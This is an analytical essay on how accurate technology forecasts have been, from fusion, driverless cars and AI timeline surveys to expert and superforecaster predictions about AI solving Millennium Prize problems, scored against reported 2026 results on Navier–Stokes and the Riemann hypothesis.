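*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that named a year. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year, so a forecast made in 2000 about 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. Forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and those with longer horizons succeeded 14% of the time. Of the nine attributes tested, only the horizon and the method made a significant difference, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

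A rate of 14% sounds dreadful, but this is a strict rule for events that come at random. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate and the forecaster knows it exactly, so she names the true median date. Her chance of success is

2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3) ≈ 21%

and no choice of date would raise it above about 22%. So the long-range forecasters did worse than someone with perfect knowledge of the hazard rate, but not hopelessly worse. The short-range forecasters did better than that, presumably because many of the events were already in preparation.

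Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much higher average score, 0.76, for 81 statements about the technology of 2020. The statements came from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system, and could give partial credit. The average was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for physical ones such as vehicles, armour and guns.

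Kott and Perconti compare their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and an army fielded it in 2003, Kott and Perconti count a success. Under the 30% rule, the forecast would fail because the weapon had to arrive between 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to score, and they acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that appeared without being forecast. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in the conclusion that long-range forecasts work.

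Their list does contain at least two negative forecasts, that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms. Two forecasts are too few for a meaningful hit rate. A small study they cite is better balanced. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care, and forecasters predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. Random guessing would do that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though again the total doesn't show whether the "no" predictions were more accurate than the "yes" predictions.

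In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), the historian George Wise checked predictions that Americans made in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change, and specific expertise made no difference. If people mostly predict the status quo because they see no way past present obstacles, this result is evidence against both Clarke's law and its opposite. But people also predict the status quo because they think nobody will want the new thing, and Wise's comparison doesn't separate these reasons.

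### Dated predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it in 15 to 25 years. Every predicted date that had already passed was too early, because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

The cluster around twenty years may show that the predictors were guessing, as people often claim, but in the earlier model with one missing tool, the best forecast also stays a fixed number of years away until the tool appears. Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. They had misread a column of their spreadsheet that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and the data didn't mark who was an expert. They agreed that this was a mistake when Katja Grace of AI Impacts later pointed it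 out.

Early AI forecasts were not all optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that when Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, most said human-level AI would take 50 years or more. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the majority's forecast, which is rarely quoted, was right.

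### Two wordings, 77 years apart

Large surveys avoid the problem of choosing whom to quote. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied (21%). They asked most of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when the same would be true of every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave an even chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122 years. (Many accounts give 44 and 121.)

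An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the gap came back in later surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for an even chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
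| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations also first had to estimate when truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, and then when a job they expected to be among the last would be. Someone who had just said 50 years for AI researchers would naturally give a higher number for all occupations. Thinking about particular hard jobs may also have reminded people of what machines can't yet do, which would make the occupations wording a kind of accidental experiment on forecasting from present difficulty. This is only a guess, because the survey changed several things at once.

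A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer from people asked for a year was an even chance that AI researchers' jobs would be automated within 50 years, while the median from people asked for a probability was 10% for the same period. In 2023, this difference in wording alone moved the forecast of when machines could do every task from 17 years away to 34.

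Most respondents evidently did not base their answers on a settled view of how AI would develop. Their forecasts can still help predict which things will come first, but they are weak evidence about when, because the number of years predicted can double with the wording of the question.

### How the milestones turned out

In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when 32 narrower milestones would be reached, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023, using the answers of people who had been asked to name a year. By his reading, the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have been reached by then, and he judged that ten had been. Many of the judgements were close, so he gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number reached.

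He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer. So on average, their dates for the near future were neither too early nor too late.

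The researchers' judgement of which milestones were harder added almost nothing to the accuracy of their forecasts. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same chance, at the researchers' own average of about 29%, would have scored 0.215. Levermore's method may understate what their judgement added, because he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest figure the researchers had given. He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest, but giving every milestone the same chance is a fairer comparison.

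The average also hides large errors in opposite directions. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The years since have made the contrast greater:

| Milestone | Even chance by, in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker level | 2019 | Reached in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from the screen image | 2021 | Not reached by 2023 |
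| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not reached by 2023; robots were still slower in 2025 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Arguably reached in 2026 |

The forecast date for the Putnam was 26 years too late. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student had scored 90. The researchers had expected AI to fold laundry before it succeeded at the Putnam, which is the order that human difficulty would suggest, but the Putnam came first.

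In 2023 the respondents brought many dates forward, but their forecast for mathematics was still too late. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and it took three. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. This is what one would expect if people judge how far off an achievement is largely by what present systems can do, though a sensible forecaster would also have changed her forecast that year.

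### Experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers.

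Four of these questions concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for understanding long texts), and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did so in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
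|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 30,000. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four. The superforecasters, who had the best general record, underestimated AI the most.

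Both groups made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual total was about 10,000.

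Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast helped considerably, but even the medians didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Assuming that present conditions will continue is therefore a respectable method for a mixed set of questions over two or three years, although the no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI tests.

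People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports something similar for one-year forecasts. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, and the slight edge for the later group was statistically insignificant. So we can't use forecasters' recent records to decide whose long-range date to trust.

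### Fusion and driverless cars

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. A 1980 US law set the goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000. No fusion plant had supplied electricity to a grid by 2026. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules to produce that light. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin research in 2034 and to use the full fusion fuel in 2039, but it will not generate electricity.

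Some fusion forecasts were more careful than Bhabha's. In 1976 American planners drew up several budgets and projected that the largest would lead to a demonstration plant by about 1990 and that the smallest never would. Spending later fell below the smallest budget, so the 1990 date was never fairly tested. It was also a weak forecast, because it depended on money nobody had promised.

Some forecasters also made a good case for pessimism. In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a leading fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Trouble with Fusion* that the fast neutrons from the usual fuel would damage any reactor and make it too large, complicated and expensive for a power company to want. He based this on difficulties engineers could already see, and more than forty years later he still looks right about the timing.

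Forecasts about driverless cars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as a task that would be very hard to write as rules for a computer. That year the best vehicle in the US Defense Department's desert race for driverless vehicles covered about seven of 142 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and by October 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

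Later forecasts about self-driving cars were too optimistic. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for taxi fleets by 2021, and John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these predictions came true on time, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022.

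Waymo, Google's sister company, did open a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was providing several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a handful of American cities. A prediction in 2015 that the public would be able to hail an empty car within five years was therefore right, though not a prediction that people could stop learning to drive. The early cars could already handle most ordinary driving, and the remaining work lay in situations so rare that they were hard to count in advance.

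### Goals that seemed close around 1970

In *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Gelman, a statistician, collects other cases where people expected too much. His fellow blogger Mark Palko supplied fusion, artificial intelligence, the war on cancer and the artificial heart. Gelman adds intellectual projects such as game theory, psychotherapy and Keynesian economics, which people around 1970 thought were close to solving the main problems in their fields. Both men attribute this optimism to a long run of earlier successes. Engineers had taken only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that fitted in a submarine, so after the hydrogen bomb, a fusion power station seemed close.

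That explanation is plausible, but Gelman and Palko asked only for goals that proved harder than expected. Readers soon offered examples of goals that proved easier, such as increasing harvests enough to prevent the famines people had feared, and improving computer chips for fifty years.

Whether the forecast for the artificial heart came true also depends on the exact goal. The surgeon Denton Cooley put one into a patient in Houston in April 1969, outside the official programme, and it kept the patient alive for about 64 hours until a transplant. Palko nevertheless says that the US National Institutes of Health missed its target of putting one into a person by the end of the 1960s. There was no artificial heart by 1970 that most patients could live with for decades, and there still isn't.

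### AI models as forecasters

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of test on AI models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built a set of questions called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They then put the questions to six models and scored the answers about advances that came after each model's training data ended.

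The models were right 45% to 53% of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%, because the researchers had altered some of the advances into plausible ones that didn't happen. The models did much better at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose correctly 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. So a model can often identify a promising method without being able to predict whether the advance will happen by a given date.

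All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four to 26 months, depending on the model. For example, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 when researchers would find a certain new way of strengthening opioid painkillers. Its forecast was November 2029, based on present difficulty, specifically the complexity of the work. The result came out in December 2025.

The lateness is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the date questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so every correct date was at most seven months after that. A forecaster who thinks an advance is equally likely to come in any month of the next five years should name a date two and a half years away, and she would be late on every one of these questions. Choosing questions this way reveals almost only forecasts that were too late,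 whereas Kahn and Wiener's scoring could reveal only those that were too early.

That problem doesn't affect the results for "yes" and "no" questions or a comparison with people. On 100 advances in AI research, with the same background documents, people got 73% right and the older model GPT-4o got 52.5%. But the people answered after the events, and the only safeguard against their already knowing the results was an instruction to skip anything they recognised.

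### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts looking twenty years or more ahead in energy, transport, medicine, space and weapons have mostly erred by expecting advances too early. Forecasts about computing and communication did much better over the same periods, probably because people could extend steady trends. In AI, the direction of the error has depended on the kind of task. Predictions made before about 1990 often expected human-level AI far too early, as did many later predictions about robots and driverless cars. Forecasts made since 2016 about language, programming and especially mathematics have mostly expected advances too late. For forecasts only a few years ahead, extending a trend or even assuming no change is hard to beat, except where progress suddenly speeds up.

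These directions are only rough, since many of the collections could reveal only one kind of error. The collections also mix forecasts made in different ways and for different reasons. Kahn and Wiener extended trends, Ford was advertising a product, and the AI researchers didn't have to explain their dates.

None of these studies isolates forecasts made from present difficulty. Wise came closest by separating predictions of the status quo from predictions of change, but he didn't sort them by the forecaster's reasons. The 2016 survey is an indirect test, because its respondents presumably judged most milestones by how hard they looked, and their ordering of the milestones barely improved their score. For a proper test, researchers would have to ask experts to rate the difficulty of many open problems and, separately, to predict when each would be solved. They would then have to wait long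 enough to see whether the difficulty ratings predicted the order and dates of the solutions better than a base rate did.

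## Forecasts about AI and the great open problems of mathematics

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked several hundred people how likely AI was to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also collected their written reasons, which most collections of forecasts leave out. AI systems resolved two of these problems in the autumn of 2026, one of them with a mathematician, so readers can now check the reasons as well as the probabilities.

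### What the panel forecast

The experts belonged to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 people who make new forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers from 277 of them, as well as from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, think-tank researchers and people from the AI industry, so probably few did research in mathematics.

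The question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 81%, a tenth were 95% or higher, and a tenth were 10% or lower.

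For the two nearer dates, the past record alone would have led to almost the same numbers. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a chance of

1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3) ≈ 19%

by the end of 2030, 9% by the end of 2027 and 46% by the end of 2040. The match is partly a coincidence, because the panel's question required help from AI as well as a solution. But the median expert evidently didn't expect AI to speed things up much before 2030.

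### The reasons they gave

Many people with low forecasts cited that record of one solution in 25 years, and added that some of the problems had been open for more than a century. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored the record or argued that AI had changed the conditions behind it. So the two groups disagreed more about whether to assume that present conditions would continue than about the past.

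They also drew different conclusions from the same test scores. AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its scores were rising on FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems. The optimists expected this progress to continue. A mathematician on the panel objected that the Olympiad gives gifted school students an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others noted that AI models still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

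The pessimists mainly argued that these problems needed deep new concepts and that AI models could only recombine old ones. One specialist wrote that models could get new results with known techniques, but only results that a top mathematician would find very easy. Several people thought that progress would take an entirely new type of AI system. A few argued that reinforcement learning might stop working once a model is as good as the best humans, because it rewards the model for good answers and so somebody has to supply problems with answers that can be scored.

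The optimists replied that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because it has a clear structure and computers can check proofs. Most of them thought somewhat better language models would be enough if they worked with mathematicians and tools such as Lean, a programming language for writing machine-checkable proofs.

Each side could also quote an authority. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a prediction-market question, traces the remark to an interview with the German newspaper Die Zeit. On the other side, one expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of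 the problems.

### Dan Mayland's 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland is a professional superforecaster who also worked on the panel's research. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains how he reached his numbers.

Mayland began with the definitions. AI counts as having substantially assisted if five specialists would agree that its part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which must first appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians. The wait for the Poincaré conjecture was about seven years. Mayland gave a 2% chance of a "yes" for 2027, since somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 and the institute would have had to accept it almost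 as soon as the two years were up.

For the later dates he considered the base rate but thought that one solution in 25 years was too generous, because the problems were on average about a hundred years old. This was a mistake because the institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so the list could not have included one solved in 1950. The years before 2000 therefore could not contain a success and shouldn't count as failures. Counting them would cut the estimated rate to about a quarter of its value.

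The mistake hardly affected his forecast, because he relied mostly on Hassabis's remark. He considered whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating, and decided the remark deserved a good deal of weight. He also thought there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040. He forecast 40% for 2030, twice the median of both the experts and the superforecasters, and 80% for 2040.

Mayland also tried not to let the problems' present difficulty influence his forecast too much. He judged them extremely hard by human standards, but he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for humans are often easy for AI, and vice versa. He then imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He decided he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI wasn't going to get worse.

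### Forecasts that named a date

On the forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor, in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), posted a question that 230 people had answered by about November 2025. Related questions on the site had far fewer forecasters:

| Question | Combined forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 38% | 230 |
| When will the next one be solved? | September 2031 | 61 |
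| When will AI, working independently, solve one and have the proof published in a journal? | June 2035 | 20 |
| When will the Yang–Mills mass gap be solved? | May 2052 | 21 |
| When will the Riemann hypothesis be solved? | December 2059 | 21 |
| When will P versus NP be solved? | September 2072 | 21 |

The exact dates mean little, because a median of about twenty forecasts could move by years if half a dozen people changed their minds. Another copy of the third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, with a 26.5% chance that it happens before 2030.

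The computer scientist William Gasarch polled researchers about P versus NP in 2002, 2012 and 2019. In each poll, between half and two thirds of respondents expected a solution before 2100. In *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022), Gasarch recalls one respondent's advice that nobody should be more than 1/ln(x) confident in a prediction x years ahead, which allows 43% confidence at ten years and 23% at 75 years. Gasarch doubted that anyone would settle P versus NP in his lifetime, because he had seen no progress on it.

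Gasarch also recalls asking Larry Washington, a number theorist at the University of Maryland, in 1989 when someone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Washington said within ten years. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and published the corrected version in 1995. About the Riemann hypothesis, Washington told Gasarch, "In your lifetime but not in mine." Washington was about ten years older than Gasarch, so this was a precise forecast. Gasarch described both of them as in good health in 2022, four years before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so Washington was apparently too pessimistic about seeing a proof in his own lifetime.

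### The Navier–Stokes equations

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. The prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps doing so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against such a "blowup" by smoothing out differences in speed.

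OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that blowup can happen. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, then spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster and faster. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If a ball of fluid shrinks to a tenth of its width while moving ten times as fast, it has a thousandth of the volume and a hundred times the energy per unit of volume, so its total energy falls to a tenth.

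OpenAI's agents began working on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, in groups that tried different versions of each. About a hundred agents took roughly 50 hours to settle a related question, showing that a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force can blow up. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work for one agent. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

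People had done much of the groundwork. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the agents used, and Córdoba said he was a little in shock. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the same approach on a fluid without viscosity. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had worked for almost a year with AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but says it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the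 result a milestone and stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

OpenAI started its effort because of a rumour that two Millennium problems had already been solved. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the easier problem without viscosity, but it apparently convinced OpenAI's researchers that an attempt was worthwhile. People's beliefs about difficulty can therefore affect when a problem is solved, because nobody spends a century of agent time on a problem that everyone thinks is hopeless.

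The result also depended on the exact wording of the problem. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and in the other two, blowup can happen when a force is allowed. OpenAI's agents proved the two that allow a force. Scientific American calls the force an often-ignored piece of the problem. The proof settles the prize question as written, but not whether a viscous fluid can blow up with no outside force.

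### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any n. When n is a trillion, the estimate is about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion primes. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √n, which is a million when n is a trillion.

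Riemann related the error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one vertical line. A zero at a distance d from the line would let the error grow roughly like n^(1/2 + d). Before 2026 mathematicians knew only that d was less than 1/2 for every zero. They couldn't rule out zeros with d arbitrarily close to 1/2, so they couldn't show that the error grows no faster than n^c for any fixed c less than 1.

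AI models made three advances on the problem in a little over three months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The model's first 650 ideas all failed, but in a second attempt, about 60 copies working together raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

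On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it puts every nontrivial zero of the zeta function within 3/8 of the critical line. There are about 2 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and the result limits the error in estimating that count to roughly 10²¹. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹². In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a human who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal.

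Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with Claude. By his own account, he supplied the opening ideas and Claude did much of the later work, some of it in areas where he had little expertise. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge published it only as Lean code because he had not yet mastered all of it well enough to write a paper.

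The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but a reader only needs to know that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that a reliable program accepts every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared its theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

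On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all his checks the next day. His attempt to explain the proof to human readers was already 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean code for thirteen steps that it did not prove in ordinary language. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to digest the proof.

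### How the forecasts did

Taken literally, the low forecasts for 2027 are almost certain to be right. The two-year wait would last until September 2028 even if it began when OpenAI released its proof. The wait for the Riemann hypothesis may not have started, because there is no published paper yet. The median expert's 10% was therefore a good forecast, and Mayland's 2% was better.

The forecasts for 2030 are still open. The institute could accept a solution by then if it appears in a qualifying publication by the end of 2028, but a wait as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture would last into the 2030s. OpenAI also says that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows what is at stake:

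| Forecast for 2030 | Score if the institute accepts a solution in time | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (top of the lowest quarter of experts) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (bottom of the highest quarter of experts) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Even the first case wouldn't refute the 20%. All 277 experts answered the same question, so the outcome will test their forecasts only once. If the institute accepts a solution in time, that will favor the people who said 50% over those who said 10% by a factor of five, which is some evidence that they understood AI better but far from proof.

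Most people who wanted to know when AI would be able to solve such problems, however, didn't care about the prize rules. As forecasts of AI's ability, the experts' medians look too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Experts who read the rules carefully may have given low numbers because of the rules alone, and a reader can't tell their answers from those of experts who doubted that AI could solve the problems. Anyone who read 10% by 2027 as an estimate of what AI would be able to do was badly misled.

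The error is clearer in the Metaculus dates. The forecast for the next problem put the chance of a solution before October 2028 at only one in four. The median date for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that median implies about a 2% chance of a proof within the first year. The 38% chance that AI would solve the next problem looks reasonable. One of the questions may not resolve for years, since it requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

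Hassabis's forecast was wrong in its details, since his year and a half ended in July 2026 without a proof and another company found one first. But he identified the problem most likely to be solved, and the proof came only about two months after his deadline. People who gave the remark some weight without fully believing it, as Mayland did, probably judged it about right.

### Which reasons held up

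The argument that the problems needed deep new concepts predicted poorly. Mathematicians had long expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need them too, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced none and instead found hidden connections between old ones. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* describes some of the earlier human work that the proof drew on. The pessimists were right that models were good at recombining known techniques, but they underestimated what recombining them could prove.

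The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a better example of what the pessimists meant. Alpöge describes one of its ideas as new and shocking, but other mathematicians haven't yet worked through enough of the proof to judge. The pessimists' argument also depended on the claim that AI couldn't contribute new ideas. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought that it already had in August. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the problem about the proportion of zeros had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide.

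The claim that a new type of system would have to replace language models also looks wrong. Alpöge worked with a language model, a proof checker and his own knowledge, which is very close to what the optimists had described. A language model plus Lean could count as a new type of system, since it combines a neural network with formal logic. But that description doesn't fit the Navier–Stokes result well, because OpenAI's agents had found the proof before another model wrote it in Lean.

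Lean does help answer the argument about training. A proof checker can score a proof that no human has seen, so the people who train a model don't need to know the answer. This works only where a computer can check the result, which is one reason not to assume the same pace in other fields.

The trend in FrontierMath scores was informative about AI's progress, but any single score was misleading. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. In another round of questions, only 23% of the panel's experts had expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. But saturation gave little warning that AI could solve major research problems, because the top score came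 in the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof.

Anthropic's remarks in August show how hard the next step was to foresee, even for those close to the work. The company wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The November proof doesn't refute this, because the statement was only about those techniques, but few readers would have guessed that a proof was three months away. Anthropic also describes the model as skeptical at first that it could make progress, possibly because it had learned from its training data how hard such problems are. If so, the model had learned from the people who wrote that data to base forecasts on present difficulty.

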